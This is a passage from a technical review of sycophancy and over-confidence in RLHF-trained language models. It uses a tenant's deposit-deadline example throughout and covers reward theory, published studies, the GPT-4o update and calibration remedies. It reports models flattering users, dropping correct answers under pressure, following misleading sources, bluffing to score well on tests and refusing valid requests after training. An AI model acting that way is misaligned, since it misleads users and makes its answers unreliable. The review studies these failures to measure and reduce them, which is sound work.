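The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers and is positive when answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than answers overall. On the right, $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and $\Delta$ is the mean reward of those answers minus the mean reward of the others. As before, $\beta$ is the penalty strength, but Shapira and colleagues use the same letter for its inverse.

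Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers accept the tenant's 45-day limit, every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The approximation predicts a rise of $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.21$, to 51%. The exact solution multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.5/0.5} = e$, from 0.43 to 1.17, so the share rises to about 54%. In the Bradley–Terry model, raters need only a mild bias to produce a reward gap of 0.5, choosing the agreeing answer 62% of the time.

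The effect is much smaller when the starting model rarely agrees with the user. If only 1% of its answers accept the 45-day limit, the same gap raises the share to just under 3%. A model that reliably gives the right rule whatever the user says is therefore fairly safe. Questions about a recently amended rule are riskier, because the model's pretraining text probably contains both the old and new limits.

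Strong optimisation can reduce agreement even when agreeing answers have the higher mean reward, because the highest-scoring answers dominate. Suppose agreeing answers all earn 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear, earns 4. Corrections then average only 0.4. Weak optimisation ($\beta = 5$) raises agreement from 30% to 32%, but strong optimisation ($\beta = 0.5$) lowers it from 30% to 1%. Similarly, a few very high-scoring agreeing answers could increase agreement even if corrections had the higher mean.

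### Why raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had earlier found a preference for agreement in real training data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public set of helpfulness judgments and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

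Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than endorsements, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, so these answers were unusually persuasive. Still, the result suggests that a lawyer who writes a reference answer for the tenant should explain that the limit was 45 days until last year, not just state that it is 30.

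Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap depends on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. However, a developer cannot tell which kind has the higher mean reward just by counting which wins more often. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their mean reward is about 0.1 lower, because the tenth answer's large reward deficit outweighs the small advantages of the other nine.

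Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer may seem kinder, or the rater may share the user's mistake, like a lawyer who also remembers the old limit. If shared mistakes matter a good deal, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. They offer this as a conjecture and do not test it. It is relevant to expert work because one person may write both a question and the criteria for marking it. A lawyer may be fooled by an error in a question written from memory, though not by one planted on purpose.

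### Tests on reward models and trained policies

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Across the three reward models, agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

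The researchers next used best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on questions where the reward gap favoured it and less common where the gap favoured correction, as the theory predicts. But the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the answers, so a close match is not very surprising.

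In another comparison, one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. This links the training to sycophancy, but the comparison covers only one model and does not show that raters' preference for agreement caused the change.

The reward measurements may also partly reflect style. The agreeing answers came from an instruction to support the user, and the correcting answers came from an instruction to put accuracy first. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing answers may have scored well for their encouraging tone, and they did not control for length.

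Sharma and colleagues had obtained more mixed results with Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly gave feedback that matched users' stated opinions of a text and repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, fewer of the chosen answers repeated these mistakes or agreed with wrong suggestions. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

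### Legal answers under pressure

*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, a study in the 2026 programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether models keep correct legal answers when someone objects without legal support. Its 180 questions focus on US law and include bar-exam-style problems and contract clauses. Across 6,305 interactions, models abandoned initially correct answers in 62.1% of cases.

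On questions with four options, models adopted the researchers' planted wrong answer 49.6% of the time. If models had abandoned their answers at the overall rate and then picked at random among the other three options, they would have chosen the planted one only about 21% of the time. So they seem to have followed the objection, not merely lost confidence in their first answer.

Ordinary disagreement could be more effective than a claim to be a lawyer at getting a model to change its answer. The model that best resisted claims of attorney authority still changed its answer on 70.7% of items when the user simply disagreed. The model that ranked second-safest on a score that gives extra weight to claims of authority kept its answer through a sequence of challenges on fewer than 7% of items. A law firm that tested chatbots only with messages from supposed senior partners could therefore choose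 the wrong one.

Accuracy on the first question was also a poor predictor of sycophancy. All the models were between 60.0% and 68.9% accurate, but their scores on the study's sycophancy index ranged from 0.17 to 0.78.

Other research partly supports the finding that plain disagreement sways models. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found that when the user objected once, a flat statement of disagreement swayed their reasoning more than an appeal to authority. Such statements swayed the models at rates ranging from 31.49% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview to 78.88% for GPT-5.4-Mini, so recent models still have the problem. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic towards assertions than questions, especially first-person assertions. The tenant may therefore get a better answer by asking "Is the limit 45 days?" than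 by writing "I believe the limit is 45 days."

*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* tested finished models and did not compare them before and after RLHF. Its results are strong evidence that legal chatbots can be unreliable under pressure, but they do not show which training step is responsible.

### Misleading sources in law and medicine

A model can also defer to a document. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, used a language model to help write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing it. They tested seven models with no documents, with the correct documents, and with documents in which details such as dates and exceptions had been changed to point to a wrong answer. For comparison, they did the same with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The table shows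 the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Law: no source | Law: correct source | Law: misleading source | Medicine: no source | Medicine: correct source | Medicine: misleading source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
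| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

Six of the seven models did worse than random guessing (25%) on the legal questions when the source was misleading. They were allowed to disregard a source that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading, but mostly followed it anyway. Correct sources helped far more in law than in medicine, which suggests that the models had retained much less legal knowledge than medical knowledge.

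Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable in law, but their figures give only limited support for this. With misleading sources, four of the seven models scored lower in medicine than in law, and five of the seven lost more points in medicine, relative to their score without a source. The claim rests mainly on the two GPT-OSS models, one of which the paper uses to illustrate how accuracy declines as more of the text becomes misleading. The paper also reports that larger models are more easily misled, but within the Qwen family the larger model resisted slightly better in both fields, and the two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same in law.

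The study tests deference to documents, which is not quite the same as agreement with a user's view. Following a supplied source is often right. If the tenant pastes in the current statute and the model was trained on the old one, the model should follow the current one. Even a lawyer might not notice a changed date in an official-looking document unless she had another copy. Molfetta and colleagues also did not compare models before and after RLHF, so the study cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

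### Illogical requests about medicines

The clearest medical evidence comes from requests with a premise that the model can recognise as false. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of brand and generic names for the same drug. In one example, a user asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

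GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 such requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. The larger Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only in 21 cases. These models are now old and the test is narrow, but it shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still not use it to question a request. In law, a tenant might ask for a letter explaining why a 45-day limit applies, and the model might write it even though it would correctly give the limit as 30 days if she asked directly.

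Simple instructions helped a good deal. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse and should first recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and explained why. Llama 3 8B also refused more often, but usually without identifying the mistake, which may leave a patient still believing that the two drugs are different.

Chen and colleagues link this behaviour to training for helpfulness. Their baseline experiment does not test that explanation, because they examined finished models and did not vary the human feedback.

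### The GPT-4o update

In a well-known case of sycophancy, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

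The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues. Suppose agreeing answers score 0.4 lower than corrections on the main reward but 0.6 higher on user ratings. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, agreeing answers score 0.2 lower overall. If the weights are equal, they score 0.1 higher, although neither source of reward has changed.

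User ratings also come from the people who asked the questions, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy. A tenant who already believes in the 45-day limit may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms it.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. Good user ratings were weak evidence against sycophancy, since people may like a sycophantic model. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

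OpenAI's account is more informative about training than most tests of finished models because the company knew what it had changed. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI believes each may have contributed. The company did not publish a comparison that added or removed only the user ratings.

### Penalising agreement

One remedy is to subtract points from answers that agree with a false view. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given question. In the notation used here, it is

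$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid A=1\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid A=0\big]}\right\}$$

with both averages taken over the starting model's answers. In the tenant example, all answers of the same kind earn the same reward, so the penalty equals the gap of 0.5. Subtracting it from each agreeing answer removes the advantage and keeps agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that meet this limit, the result is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. The aim is to lose as little as possible of the other benefits of RLHF.

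This penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so it stays at the starting model's 30%. A larger penalty could lower it, to about 14% with a penalty of 1.0.

The formula gives a different penalty for each question, which would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single penalty for all questions in which the user is wrong. They did not train a model with either version, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing the best of several answers.

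Before penalising agreement, the developer needs to know that the user is wrong. Suppose a tenant correctly says that the limit is 30 days, the starting model agrees with her 70% of the time, and the reward and $\beta$ are as before. Ordinary training would raise the rate of agreement to 86%, but training with the penalty would leave it at 70%. Where the law is unsettled, nobody can say with confidence which users are wrong, so the penalty should probably not apply.

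The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A model could avoid writing "you are right" and still draft a demand letter based on the 45-day limit. Training against a detector that misses such letters would encourage implicit agreement.

### Training with mistaken users

A developer can also write training examples in which the user is wrong. In the tenant's case, a preference pair could begin with her claim about 45 days. The preferred answer would explain the amendment, and the rejected one would agree with her.

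Chen and colleagues tried a simpler version, training two models on 300 illogical requests about drugs with refusals as the target answers. They then tested the models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason in 79 cases. Llama 3 8B's rose from 30% to 99%, with the correct reason in 70. The improvement carried over to questions about singers, writers and places, and scores on general knowledge tests barely changed.

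However, the trained models also refused some valid requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20, and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues describe this as a successful balance, partly because the models explained their refusals. But refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a legal chatbot. With only 20 requests, the estimates are rough. GPT-4o-mini's true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%.

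A likely reason is that all 300 examples taught the models to refuse. A better training set would pair each mistaken user with a similar user who is right. One tenant would claim that the limit is 45 days, and another would correct a model that had wrongly said so. A third would supply the date when she gave the landlord her address. Always agreeing and always disagreeing would both fail, so the model could do well only by checking the claim against the law.

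Instructing the reward model may also reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored. When they used the reward model to choose the best of several answers, it selected fewer sycophantic ones than it did without the request. This is easy to try, although it cannot supply legal knowledge that the reward model lacks.

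### Tests with repeated pressure and valid corrections

A single objection is a weak test because users can keep objecting. If a model has an independent 80% chance of keeping a correct answer after each challenge, it will keep the answer through five challenges only 33% of the time. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in longer conversations and recorded how soon each one gave in and how often it changed position. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, only two models reasoned less sycophantically in longer conversations than after a single objection. Appeals to authority worked better at first, while appeals to what other people think worked better when repeated.

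Tests for sycophancy also need cases where the user's correction is valid, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. Many answer changes that researchers count as sycophancy do not replace a right answer with a wrong one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a study of medical and mathematical questions that recorded sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but a switch from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave in more often when their first answer was wrong. Having models reason step by step before answering reduced sycophancy, especially when the original answer was correct.

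In real use, an objection can also be evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model's first answers are right 65% of the time, within the range of the legal study. If users object to 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, then 62% of their objections are justified, whereas none are justified in a test that challenges only correct answers. A model trained to pass such a test could learn to ignore objections that it should investigate. It would be better for the model to look up the statute again whenever the tenant objects, and change its answer only if the statute or a new fact supports her.

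Chang's *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* treats giving in too easily and doubting too much as related failures. A simple combined score for legal models is the share of valid corrections a model accepts minus the share of unsupported objections it accepts. A model that always gives in scores zero, as does one that never changes its answer. One that accepts 90% of valid corrections and 60% of unsupported objections scores 30 points. Developers should report both shares alongside the score, since a firm may consider one kind of mistake much worse than the other.

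## Over-confident answers and the failure to abstain

A model can also mislead a user who has expressed no view by sounding more certain than it should. If the tenant asks about her deposit and the model replies that she must wait until day 45, she has no reason to look up the statute. With the same information, the model could have replied that the limit used to be 45 days and that she should check whether it has changed.

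A model can express confidence through its wording or by stating a probability, such as 90%. Some researchers instead use the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer while producing them, which users normally don't see. None of these necessarily matches the model's accuracy, which is how often its answers are right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

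### Measuring calibration

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on housing law.

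| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | +15 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | +10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | −5 points |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 11.5$ points, or 0.115. It counts over-confidence and under-confidence alike, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures over-confidence separately, as average confidence minus average accuracy. In the example this is 83.5 − 74 = 9.5 points, which is lower than the ECE because the under-confidence in the last row offsets some of the over-confidence in the others.

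Small groups make the ECE unreliable. With 20 answers at 60% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap between confidence and accuracy of nearly 9 points on average, by chance.

A low ECE also doesn't make the stated confidence useful. If the model attached 74% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a lawyer could not tell which answers to check first. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help to tell them apart.

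### Raters who prefer assertive answers

Training can make a model over-confident because raters prefer assertive answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found this preference by comparing answers that differed in assertiveness and complexity. It also found that assertiveness distorted raters' judgments of whether an answer contained errors, and it offers preliminary evidence that RLHF makes a model's answers disproportionately more assertive.

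*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias in reward models, which favoured answers that expressed high confidence, regardless of their quality. It also found that RLHF tends to make models overstate their confidence. Both papers are fairly old and neither is about legal work. Lawyers may be less drawn to assertive answers because they routinely qualify their own advice.

A general preference for assertive answers makes a model's wording a less reliable sign of whether it is right. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. It uses assertive wording for 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and hedges the rest. An assertive answer is then right 86% of the time. Now suppose raters choose assertive wording over hedging 60% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. This gives a reward gap of about 0.4. With $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty,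 at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of assertive wording by $e^2$, about 7.4. The model then uses assertive wording for 97% of its right answers and 76% of its wrong ones, and an assertive answer is right only 75% of the time.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested two variants of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training a policy against a reward model, as remedies. PPO-M includes explicit confidence scores in the reward model's training, so that the reward model learns to match confidence to quality. PPO-C adjusts each reward according to its distance from a running average of past rewards. Both lowered calibration error and performed comparably to ordinary PPO.

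### Marks that reward guessing

A model can also learn to be over-confident from grading that ignores how certain an answer sounds. Suppose its best guess about the tenant's deadline has a 40% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models with students who bluff in exams. They reviewed ten popular tests of these models and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up information.

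Right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing directly when developers use the marks as the training reward, as they commonly do for models that reason before answering. Published tests encourage it indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and model versions. Kalai and colleagues argue that this keeps models guessing, but they did not test the claim by training models under different marking schemes.

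Their later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

A preference pair can create the same incentive. If one answer applies the 45-day limit and the other states that the model does not know the current limit, a lawyer who misses the error will probably choose the first.

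### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 3.

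| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, and that developers should build these stated penalties into the tests they already use. If a test hides the penalty, a cautious model does well under some values and a bold one under others, and people can keep arguing about which value is fair. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every level by adjusting when it abstains.

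The 2026 article reports tests of this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four leading models of late 2025, all since succeeded by newer versions. It also reports tests of a simple check, in which a model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows percentages of all questions, asked without mentioning any penalty. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the article's average scores, so rounding may put them off by about a point.

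| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed a third to two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered accuracy for every model. A developer who reports only accuracy therefore has a reason to leave the check out.

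Just stating the penalty also helped. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question included the scoring rules, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero with the scoring rules and no check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Kalai and colleagues used default settings and do not present this as a fair comparison between models. SimpleQA is also very different from legal advice. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that follows the rule in a test may still guess when the tenant asks her question without one.

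### Confident errors in legal work

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) compared chatbots' own confidence ratings with the correctness of their answers to legal problems. The rate of high-confidence errors was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. In one case, Meta AI treated as settled whether a 2018 amendment applied to earlier events, and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. It missed that the court had recalled the relevant ruling.

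The study does not present these rates as a formal estimate of calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated chatbot is sometimes wrong when it is 90% sure, so ChatGPT's rate does not necessarily indicate a fault, although Meta AI's rate is much harder to explain that way.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on forecasting the answers to 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better than someone who gave every event a 40% chance, the share of events that happened. The results are more relevant to similar forecasts, such as a client's odds of winning a lawsuit or an investor's outlook for next quarter, than to questions that a statute settles.

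*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models became more over-confident as tasks got harder, but were under-confident on some easy sets of questions. A legal chatbot could therefore look too cautious on routine questions and still be over-confident about a recently amended statute.

Commercial legal research tools make errors even though they search for sources before answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts their hallucination rate at 17% to 33%, citing a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. The tools may have improved since those tests.

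Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court cases involving content invented by generative AI, mostly fake citations. A May 2026 copy had 1,455 cases. According to the legal AI vendor Vaquill, the list had 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. These figures cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. The list may also be growing because courts have become better at spotting them.

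None of this shows that RLHF caused the invented citations or the other errors, since all of the evidence comes from deployed models.

Pretraining alone can lead a model to invent facts, even when the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, before any further training, a pretrained model's error rate in generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate in classifying statements as valid or invalid. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the model's error rate is at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same may be true of obscure trial court decisions.

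This argument does not explain why models garble well-known cases, which appear in many documents. Kalai and colleagues, writing about references in general, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

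OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, and compared the probability the model gave each option with its accuracy. The two matched closely before this training and less closely afterwards. Legal studies lack this kind of before-and-after comparison, but OpenAI's covers only one old model and measures probabilities that users don't see, rather than the confidence expressed in the answers they read.

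### Rewards for accurate probabilities

If a model states a probability, training can reward it for getting the probability right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a long-established measure of forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

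Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model reports 60% confidence, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, or 0.36 on average. If it reports 95%, it earns almost 1 when right but −0.90 when wrong, and the average falls to 0.24. A well-calibrated model earns $p^2$ on average for an answer with probability $p$ of being right, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

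That last property does not hold for every proper scoring rule. If the logarithmic rule replaced the squared term, the 60% answer would score −0.07 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it, which would score zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with seven billion parameters, on questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on right-or-wrong marks and gives averages for six sets of questions that the training did not cover.

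| | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary training harms calibration, but on the original task calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose so much. In both settings, accuracy and calibration error add up to 1 after ordinary training, which implies that the model reported almost complete confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.69 on the original task.

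RLCR's calibration error was 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, so a developer could not safely train it on contract law and then trust its stated probabilities on housing law. A separate model that predicted whether each answer was right did almost as well, with errors of 0.07 on the original task and 0.24 on unfamiliar questions, but it requires running two large models.

These methods need to know which answers are right, which is a serious limit in law. If lawyers mark the answers and miss mistakes, the model will learn to predict their approval. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and lawyers approve all of those and half of the wrong ones. Training would then reward an average stated confidence of 80%. The developer's test would also show good calibration if the same lawyers marked it.

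*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows how RLCR relates to the penalties described above. Suppose a system answers only when the model's confidence $q$ is at least some threshold $t$. A right answer then earns $1 - t$, a wrong one earns $-t$, and abstaining earns zero, which is the earlier marking rule multiplied by $1 - t$. Adding up this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives

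$$2\int_0^q (y - t)\,dt = 2qy - q^2 = y - (q-y)^2$$

because $y^2 = y$ when $y$ is 0 or 1. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, and a law firm could choose its own threshold later without retraining.

In practice, such training may stall. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from confidence values it happens to produce. If it states 95% in all eight sampled answers, training can favour the right answers over the wrong ones, but there is no example of 60% confidence to reinforce. *RL-ARC* (2026) differs by also using the confidence the model states during its reasoning, before the final answer.

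### Training a legal reward model to prefer abstention

Developers can also include abstention in preference data. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, using 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question came with a reference answer and the supporting passage from a collection of 4,876.

The researchers gave each question to four language models under six conditions. In three, the model received the supporting passage and nine irrelevant ones. In the other three, it received ten irrelevant passages, none from the relevant part of the source. The researchers chose the irrelevant passages at random, by keyword search or by a search based on meaning. The searches made the task harder because they returned passages that looked relevant.

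This produced 2,400 answers. An AI judge recorded whether each one attempted the question and, if so, whether the passages supported it and whether it was correct and complete. When the supporting passage was present, the team preferred an attempt to a refusal, then compared attempts on support, correctness and completeness, in that order. When the passage was missing, they preferred a refusal to any attempt, even a correct one.

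LEGALREWARDBENCH contains 1,220 preference pairs, excluding ties, and most of them concern when to answer. In 610 pairs an answer was preferred to a needless refusal, and in 347 a refusal was preferred to an unsupported answer. Only 56 pairs were decided on legal correctness and 38 on completeness. An unrelated Chinese benchmark built by Huang and colleagues has the same name.

No lawyer checked the original AI judge's labels. Three other AI judges labelled the same answers, and their labels kept the same answer ranked higher in 91.7% of the pairs and reversed the order in 1.2%. They agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was an attempt or a refusal. On whether the passages supported the answer, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.379, though kappa is lower when one label dominates, and most answers had full support. All four AI judges could also make the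 same mistakes about Victorian law, which agreement between them would not reveal.

Franzone and colleagues trained models on the pairs with DPO and tested how often each model scored the preferred answer higher. The table shows these percentages. Guessing would give 50%. The general data are preference pairs from other fields that also compare answers with supplied documents.

| Training data | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
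|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| General pairs | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Legal pairs | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| General and legal pairs | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Legal pairs, balanced for length | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| General and balanced legal pairs | 81.4 | 84.9 |

The original legal preference pairs helped very little. When the evidence was missing, the preferred refusals averaged about 12 tokens and the rejected attempts 104. When the evidence was there, the preferred attempts averaged about 94 tokens and the rejected refusals about 11. Length therefore predicted which response was preferred in both cases, and this could distort the scores. The team rewrote refusals and rejected answers to bring their length and structure closer to those of good answers. With these pairs and the general data, Ministral-8B gained 25.6 points.

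Some of that gain may come from the rewriting. The test pairs had been rewritten in the same way, so a model trained on rewritten answers had an advantage in recognising their style. The test also covered only about 20 questions, despite its 280 pairs, because the team split the data by question and used 80% for training. The test pairs also included the development set, which researchers normally use to make choices during a project.

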